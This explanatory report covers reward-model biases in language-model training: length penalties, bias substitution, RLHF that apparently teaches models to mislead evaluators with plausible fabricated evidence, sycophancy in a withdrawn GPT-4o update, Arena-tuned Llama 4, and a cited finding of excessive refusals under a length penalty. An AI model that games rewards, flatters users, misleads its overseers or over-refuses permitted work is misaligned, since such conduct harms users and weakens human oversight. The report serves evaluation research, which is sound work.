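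Researchers have suggested ways to stop a model from exploiting a rubric. *MetaRubric* changes the criteria during training in response to the model's replies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but randomly chooses which criteria to score, so the model can't always rely on the same easy ones.

### When one bias replaces another

Correcting one bias can create a different problem, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Suppose the assistant could add this sentence to reply A: "I can't tell whether the disk has another fault, so check tomorrow that tonight's backup finished." The sentence would be useful, but it would make the reply longer and less certain.

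Suppose a reply includes a sentence that expresses warranted uncertainty. The reward model adds 0.3 because the sentence makes the reply longer and deducts 0.2 because it makes the reply sound less confident. The sentence gains 0.1, so training encourages it. If the developer adds a length penalty that cancels the 0.3, the sentence loses 0.2 and training discourages it. The assistant then sounds more certain than it should, even though the penalty targets only length.

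This can happen when a reward model responds to several features that are related to each other but only partly related to quality. Length and confidence are two such features. Models can write more when they are unsure because they add qualifications, and earlier research has found that reward models give higher scores to confident wording.

Length is also related to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery, although this comparison can't show that it would.

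### A length penalty that made answers worse

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and three strengths of length penalty, including none. They ran the training four times at each strength. The values of λ in this table are points deducted per 100 tokens:

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per reply | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
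| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The strongest penalty shortened replies by 17% compared with no penalty, but the model got many more open questions wrong and became worse at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Testing only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have made the penalty look successful.

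The penalty must have caused the damage, because training without it left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged. The model may have been exploiting the reward model's preference for confidence, but this is less certain. Stated confidence rose by only four percentage points, while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether confidence had more influence on the reward after the penalty.

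The size of the effect is also uncertain. At λ = 8, the 95% interval for accuracy on open questions ran from 29% to 52%. The results at λ = 4 were in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Flattery, measured by how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user challenged it, didn't change significantly at either strength.

Other research suggests the side effect depends on the model. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Miao and others, who used the same kind of penalty on different models. Quality also declined late in training, but the remaining fault was that the models tended to refuse requests out of excessive caution.

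### Why tests on fixed replies miss the problem

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of replies. But training changes the replies the assistant writes, and the relationship between length and reward may be different in the new replies.

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this with a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the result. They applied it to five reward models, then used each one to choose the best of 64 replies to the same request. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all requests together, but rose slightly among replies to the same request, from 0.103 to 0.116.

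The second figure matters more for training because training compares replies to the same request. The correction mostly removed differences between requests that tend to get long answers and those that tend to get short ones. Three of the five reward models switched from favouring longer replies to favouring shorter ones. The correction slightly improved the chosen replies for two of the models and made them slightly worse for two others.

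Fein and colleagues had developed a different correction that worked better. It removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal calculations. The correlation between length and score among replies to the same request moved closer to zero for all five reward models, and the chosen replies improved for four. A length correction can therefore work, but the developer has to test which replies the corrected model chooses.

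Win rates and accuracy also don't measure the size of the rewards. If a correction halves every reward, the reward model still ranks every pair the same way, so its accuracy doesn't change. But in training, halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. The preference for length that led to long replies 96% of the time would then lead to them only 83% of the time.

To classify the possible results of a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare the assistant trained with it to one trained without it:

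| Quality of replies | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

No test on fixed replies can reliably distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every reply. The proof constructs four cases with the same test data, reward model and correction, but different starting models. The test results are the same in all four cases, but training leads to a different outcome in each.

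### Testing the trained assistant

As a remedy, Lamparth and colleagues propose testing the replies that result from using the corrected reward model. The developer uses it for a short training run, or to choose the best of many replies, and does the same with the uncorrected version. The developer then compares the two sets of replies on quality, length, confidence, flattery and any other feature that the correction might have affected.

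The measure of quality should be independent of the reward model, because a measure with the same faults would give the same bad replies high scores. The developer should also try at least two unrelated starting models and report how much the correction changes the spread of scores. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published papers, and none provided all the evidence needed to show that a correction had worked without side effects.

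If quality falls, the developer can apply only part of the correction, such as a quarter or half. If one of these strengths improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing something readers need.

For the firm, this means training the assistant with several length penalties and checking more than the word count. The engineer can check whether the shorter replies are still correct and whether they sound too certain. Office managers can underline unfamiliar words, because jargon can also make replies shorter. Even a good result applies only to the features the firm measured.

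### When fewer words earn a higher reward

RLVR avoids the biases of a learned reward model by checking the answer automatically, but it can still encourage bad style. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus 0.001 per token. A correct 120-token reply gets 0.88, and a correct 80-token reply gets 0.92. If the extra 40 tokens only explain the answer to the reader, including them lowers the reward by 0.04.

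In the backup example, "the 30-day retention sweep" is shorter than "the job that deletes backups older than 30 days". Both phrases would pass a check that the reply names the right cause, so the shorter one gets the higher reward even though the manager doesn't understand it.

The difference of 0.04 can have a large effect because GRPO compares each reply with the others in its group. Suppose 16 replies are all correct, and eight have 120 tokens and eight have 80. The average reward is 0.90, so the long replies are 0.02 below it and the short ones 0.02 above. Some versions of GRPO divide these differences by the group's standard deviation, which turns them into about −1 and +1. The model then gets a strong signal to be brief whenever all its answers are correct.

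The penalty can also lead the model to trade accuracy for brevity. Cutting 40 tokens from each reply reduces the penalty by 0.04, so the model would get a higher average reward from the shorter replies even if they were wrong up to four percentage points more often.

### A small model under a length penalty

Clark and colleagues tested whether this kind of reward changes a model's grammar. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, structured descriptions of events. One description listed "he" as the person acting, "mail" as the action, "a book" as the object and "the kids" as the recipients. The model had to write one English sentence containing all the information in each description.

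A program checked that each sentence was correct and properly formatted. A sentence that passed earned 1, minus λ for every token. There was nearly always a shorter and a longer way to write it, and the program accepted both:

| Construction | Shorter version | Longer version | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient first | gave his wife a gift | gave a gift to his wife | 1 |
| Object relative clause | the book the professor wrote | the book that the professor wrote | 1 |
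| Clause after a verb | knew the answer was wrong | knew that the answer was wrong | 1 |
| Position of "up" | picked up the book | picked the book up | 0 |

The last construction was a control, since neither version is shorter. Clark and colleagues trained the model with four values of λ (0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), with and without a KL penalty. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 24 training runs.

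Without the KL penalty, any length penalty led the model to omit "that" almost every time it was optional. Even at the lowest value of λ, the model used the shorter version in more than 98% of correct sentences for both constructions with an optional "that". With no length penalty, that rate ranged from 0% to 100% across runs, so training did not consistently favor either version. People use both versions and tend to include "that" when the next words are harder to predict.

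The KL penalty restrained the change, because the original model used both versions and moving away from its habits now had a cost. The earlier formula for the odds shows how much restraint to expect. When a version saves one token, the length penalty multiplies its odds by e^(λ ÷ β). Clark and colleagues used β = 0.04. If the original model chose each version half the time, these are the shares the formula predicts for the shorter version:

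| λ | Predicted share of shorter versions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 92% |

These are predictions for fully trained models, not experimental results. The measured preference also rose more gradually with the KL penalty than without it. A developer can therefore use a length penalty without forcing the model to always choose the shorter version, but a large enough penalty will still outweigh the model's original tendencies.

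### How far the habit spread

The model also left out "that" in phrases it wasn't trained on, such as "was sure the door was locked" and "spoke slowly so we could follow along". It had learned something more general than its training sentences, although these phrases involve the same optional word.

Clark and colleagues then tried four constructions that had little in common with the training examples:

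| Shorter version | Longer version | Did the length penalty increase use of the shorter version? |
|---|---|---|
| the old house's roof | the roof of the old house | Yes, but only without the KL penalty |
| ate all the cookies | ate all of the cookies | No, the original model already nearly always preferred it |
| a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | No |
| left early to catch the train | left early in order to catch the train | No |

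Only one of the four changed. Another had almost no room to change, but changing the other two would nearly always have saved at least two tokens. The model had therefore mostly learned to shorten constructions like those that had earned it a higher reward, rather than to always choose the shortest possible wording.

### Why this doesn't explain commercial models

This proof-of-concept experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar even when nobody tells the model to write densely and every version of the sentence passes the check. The result supports one step in the explanation Clark and colleagues propose for the dense style of recent models.

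But the experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, sentences of at most 64 tokens and a penalty that the researchers added. The researchers don't know whether companies used anything similar, or how close they kept their models to the originals.

The shorter sentences weren't necessarily hard to read, either. "Gave his wife a gift" is as clear as "gave a gift to his wife". The model had to use the exact phrases in each description, so it had little chance to invent jargon such as "retention sweep" or figurative phrases such as "the files argue back". The experiment therefore can't show whether a length penalty would produce such wording.

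However, Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which models wrote progressively longer reasoning as reinforcement learning continued, so training on verifiable answers doesn't automatically make a model's output shorter. It could still encourage dense wording, because a model can write more sentences while packing more into each one.

A company that trains large models could test the explanation more directly by training the same model with and without a length penalty, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the jargon and grammar in the replies. It would also need people to read both sets, because a change in grammar may not make a reply harder to understand.

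## Checking that a preferred reply still serves the reader

An office manager can see within seconds that reply D is calm and easy to follow, but would need the server's logs to tell that it is false. So a version of the assistant that wins more comparisons may only be better at seeming correct.

Harder subjects make this more likely. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke describes asking Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India. He got two long answers that broadly agreed but stressed different points, and he couldn't tell which was better. Someone in that position can still vote, and may decide by length or friendliness. Goedecke thinks people are harder to fool when they need a result. A programmer fixing a bug, for example, soon finds out whether the advice worked. He didn't measure this, but it is a good reason to watch what readers do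 with a reply as well as ask whether they like it.

### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how the length and wording of a model's explanation affect people's confidence in its answer. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini.

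In the experiment on length, 179 of the participants saw explanations in nine styles, combining three lengths with three levels of stated certainty. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in long explanations than in short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the results were 25 times as probable if length affected confidence as if it didn't. But the extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When participants' confidence in a right answer was compared with their confidence in a wrong one, it was higher for the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the briefest. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for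 the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time.

The long explanations contained more reasoning, so the study didn't test padding alone. The result is in a way more worrying, because real reasons also raised confidence without helping anyone judge the answer. Most participants knew little about the subjects, though, and an engineer might have used the extra reasoning to find the mistake.

The stated level of certainty also had a strong effect. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the model's wording matched its internal probability, people's confidence was closer to the answers' real accuracy. Yet people's answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They usually accepted the model's answer, and when they overruled it they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Similarly, a manager who learns that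 a diagnosis is uncertain still needs to know what to check or whom to ask.

Asking raters to take longer may not help much. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), where people judged whether claims were true, the correlation between time and accuracy was only 0.10. Among people who saw only a model's explanation, it was −0.54, so longer times went with lower accuracy. People who had help from a model or retrieved text also averaged more than 60% confidence in their wrong judgements.

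### Training on approval

If confident readers approve wrong answers, training a model on their approval could teach it to write more convincing wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

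The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. They also hired ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Each group judged the replies that models gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had written each reply.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong replies accepted before RLHF | Wrong replies accepted after RLHF |
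|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. The evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' replies as on the others, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. Their comments suggest that the trained models had learned to produce consistent arguments for wrong answers and more plausible fabricated evidence.

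A later review by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported serious problems with the training. The code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to 482. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given no passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right.

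The reviewers repeated the training with the Arena-based reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, so this is a partial failure to replicate.

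The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from those particular trained models, but they are much weaker evidence that RLHF has this effect when the model and its judge have the relevant facts. According to the review, Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic. This is true for the software firm, because an office manager who compares replies A and D without the logs is in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the passage.

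*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that replies can become less honest as approval rises. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's replies received an evaluator's top score, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, its replies also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). The evaluator's scores don't measure how many customers would be misled, but these results are a reason to check honesty separately when satisfaction rises.

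### Changing the assistant's manner

In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2025) varied an assistant's personality but kept the task the same. Their 150 American participants each had ten minutes to plan a day in New York with one of three versions of GPT-4o, then rated the assistant. Each version's prompt set five personality traits, including extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, to the same level: low, medium or high.

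| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence, out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
| Intention to use it, out of 7 | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Participants who finished all seven planning steps, out of 50 | 44 | 41 | 45 |

The medium version beat the low one on all six ratings in the study, which also covered enjoyment, likeability and how human the assistant seemed. It clearly beat the high version only on intelligence and likeability, so the claim that people trust a moderate personality most is less well supported. The differences in the last row are small enough to be due to chance, but the higher ratings didn't come with more finished plans.

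In a summary for their university, Desai and Rahman describe the versions as differing only in the intensity of their conversational style. That is too strong, because the prompts also affected qualities such as diligence, and the model wrote every conversation live. The low version may have given less organised advice and deserved less trust. Nobody graded the itineraries, so the study can't separate the effect of conversational style from that of the plan's quality.

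Participants also gave higher ratings when the assistant's personality was closer to their own. Most of that link disappeared after the researchers controlled for which version each person had used. Only the effect on trust remained significant, and only barely (p = 0.049). This is weak evidence for matching an assistant's personality to each customer.

### The Llama 4 version tuned for Arena

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement, quoted by Willison, gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Goedecke reports that the public version ranked 32nd when it joined the leaderboard.

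LMArena said in a statement, also quoted by Willison, that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. In these, the experimental version's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

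In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta had labelled the model experimental and that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. But readers of the leaderboard could not have known that the downloadable model would behave differently.

The case shows that a company can tune a model to win votes, and that the ranking may then be a poor guide to the model people can use. It doesn't show that voters preferred false replies. The published comparisons contain requests, replies and votes, so someone would have to check the facts in each reply to find out. We also can't attribute all 30 places to style. The experimental version dropped when Arena controlled for style, but the two versions may have differed in other ways, and models with similar scores can be many places apart.

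A company can also raise its Arena score by submitting several identical copies of a model and keeping only the best result, since some copies get more favorable votes by chance. Singh, Nan and colleagues showed this in a study of Arena presented at the NeurIPS conference. They also found that adding more Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated test whose results closely track Arena's. Either practice could improve a model's rank without making its replies more useful elsewhere.

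### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked useful separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

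Before the release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it and OpenAI tracked their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and several disliked its tone, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

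The OpenAI case shows that a model's replies can please people in a short trial and still have a fault serious enough for the developer to withdraw the model. People who look closely at style can notice such a fault before it appears in the figures. The case doesn't show that the thumbs ratings caused the flattery, because OpenAI changed several things at once and said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats sometimes made the flattery worse. It also provides little evidence about factual errors, since much of the problem was what the model encouraged people to feel and do.

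Users' thumbs ratings differ from comparisons by hired raters, who don't need comforting about their own lives. Chandna and colleagues draw this distinction while accepting that optimising for user feedback has led a production system to mislead people. But even hired raters can have a slight preference for flattery, like the one HUMAINE measured, and training can strengthen it.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it also committed to blocking a release over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B test results are good.

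### Does clear writing help people supervise AI?

*Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* argues against the distrust of good writing that these cases might encourage in developers. Its author often can't understand the reports he gets from coding agents, which are models that carry out long programming tasks. When one agent mentioned a "3-submission backtest budget", he had to ask what it meant. A commenter on the essay offered a best guess that it was a limit on tests per submission, spread over the last three submissions.

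The author thinks training may be part of the cause. An LLM judge often sees the whole record of an agent's work, so the agent isn't rewarded for repeating the context a person would need. One commenter suggests showing the judge a random fragment of it instead. Another warns against testing explanations on a weaker model, because its misunderstandings differ from those of a person who missed the earlier conversation.

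He gives three reasons why clear writing would make AI safer. Models could better explain other models' behaviour to the people supervising them. Human supervision would stay practical for longer, because people who understand reports quickly delay the work less. Dishonesty would also be easier to identify, because there would be fewer innocent misunderstandings to confuse it with.

Some of the evidence from Wen and colleagues supports him. After training, the wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. The students struggled to follow them, relied on a few tests of their own, and accepted wrong programs that passed. But training had directly rewarded passing simple tests, and Chandna and colleagues note that a 384-token output limit may also have encouraged dense code. A direct test would give people clear and tangled versions of the same faulty program and count how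 many found the fault in each.

In the question-answering results, by contrast, better writing made errors harder to notice. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, it argued more consistently, and people believed its wrong answers.

The two results are compatible because the effect of clear writing depends on what it makes clear. A plain account of what the agent did, what it found and where the evidence is helps a supervisor, who can use it to check the work, but a smoother argument for the conclusion gives the supervisor nothing more to check. Reply D would be more useful to the engineer if it cited the log entry behind its claim about the lost connection, since the engineer could then look for the entry and find that it doesn't exist.

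The claim about dishonesty also needs qualifying. Suppose a supervisor notices 100 misleading reports, of which 80 are badly written and 20 are dishonest. If better writing prevents 70 of the 80, the dishonest share rises from 20% to 67%, as the author expects. But if better writing also lets ten of the dishonest reports pass unnoticed, the supervisor sees only ten badly written reports and ten dishonest ones.

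The author concedes that better writing might make models more persuasive and encourage people to delegate more work to them. One commenter goes further, arguing that a model can state a welcome falsehood as clearly as an unwelcome truth, and that a rubric for clarity will reward whichever is easier to accept. This is true of a rubric that covers only style. The commenter's conclusion that some outputs need to "stay rough" to be safe is less convincing, because rough writing also hides true reports, as in Reply C, which is accurate but which the manager can't use.

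### Checking the facts and planting errors

The firm's engineer should check each reply claim by claim, without knowing which version wrote it. Reply A claims that the disk was full, that the deletion job had been off since 3 September, that the repair steps will work, and that the last complete backup is from two nights ago. The engineer marks each claim true, false or impossible to confirm, and notes anything important the reply leaves out. The firm can then report how many replies from each version contain a serious error, and calculate the win rate only from pairs in which both replies are correct, so that a pleasant style can't make up for a mistake.

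Customers won't have an engineer beside them, so the firm also needs to know which errors they would notice. It can take a correct reply, change one fact and keep everything else the same. These are three possible errors in reply A:

| Planted error | How the manager could notice it |
|---|---|
| The last complete backup is from last night | It contradicts the first sentence |
| The backup disk is half empty | The status screen shows a full disk |
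| The deletion job has been off since 3 October | Only the logs give the right date |

A manager who misses the date hasn't been careless, so the firm should judge the effect of style mainly on errors like the other two. Each manager sees replies one at a time, some with errors and some without, and decides whether to act on each. The firm has to count the correct replies that managers reject as well as the errors they catch, because a manager who rejects every reply will catch every error. It should run the test on a practice server and tell the managers afterwards what it changed.

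If the assistant links its claims to log entries, some planted errors should be links to entries that don't support the claim. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and other research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. The firm would want to know how many managers open the links.

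### Testing what the reader can do

Comprehension questions should be hard to answer by copying from the reply. If the firm asks why the backup failed, a manager with reply C can write "the retention sweep hasn't run" without knowing what that means. A better question is "If the server broke now, which night's files could you get back?" Participants should not have seen the earlier conversation, and they should be free to reread the reply, as customers are. Reply D might do well on this test, because a false explanation can be easy to understand.

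For a stronger test, the firm next gives each manager a practice server with a full disk and one of the replies, then records whether they complete a backup and how long it takes from opening the reply. Managers who give up or finish with a broken backup should count as slower than the time limit. If the firm timed only the reading or left out the failures, reply D would look excellent because it gives its readers nothing to do.

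Finally, the firm should ask again later. A manager may give reply D top marks in the afternoon and change their mind the next morning, after a second backup fails. Asking after a month would expose a reply that never mentioned the deletion job. Later answers can still miss problems, because busy people don't reply and a manager who hasn't noticed the failed backups is still satisfied. The server's records can show whether the backups ran.

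### Wrong replies in 400 pairs

Suppose the firm wants to know how much polish helps a wrong reply. It collects 400 past requests and has the engineer prepare a plain, correct reply and a wrong one for each. It then chooses at random 200 requests for which the wrong reply will be polished, and leaves the other 200 wrong replies plain. For the backup question, the polished version is reply D. The plain version makes the same claims:

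> The server lost its connection to the backup disk shortly after 2 a.m., and the program stopped partway, which protected the files already saved. The connection came back after a few minutes and has been stable since. No change is needed, and tonight's backup will run at the usual time.

Each pair goes to a different manager, who says which reply they would rather have received. These are the invented results:

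| Wrong reply | Pairs | Managers who preferred the wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 200 | 90 (45%) |
| Plain | 200 | 50 (25%) |

The difference is 20 percentage points. Its standard error is:

√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 200) = 0.047, or 4.7 points

The 95% interval runs from about 11 to 29 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Because the firm assigned the polish at random, it can say that polish caused the increase in these votes.

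If the firm had reported only the total, in which managers preferred the correct reply in 65% of pairs, it would have missed that the rate was 45% for the polished replies. The interval around that 45% runs from about 38% to 52%, so the firm can't rule out that managers chose the correct reply no more often than they would by chance.

The result doesn't mean the firm should make its replies less polished. In the Bradley–Terry model, going from 25% to 45% adds 0.90 to the log-odds that the wrong reply wins. If polish helped a correct reply by the same amount, a plain wrong reply would beat the polished correct one only 12% of the time. The firm should test that too, by polishing the correct replies in another set of pairs.

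But customers usually receive only one reply, with no correct one to compare it with. The votes don't measure how many managers would act on reply D if they saw it alone, so the firm still needs the planted-error test.

The votes would also be dangerous as training data, because in 140 of the 400 pairs the manager's choice would train a reward model to score a false reply above a true one.
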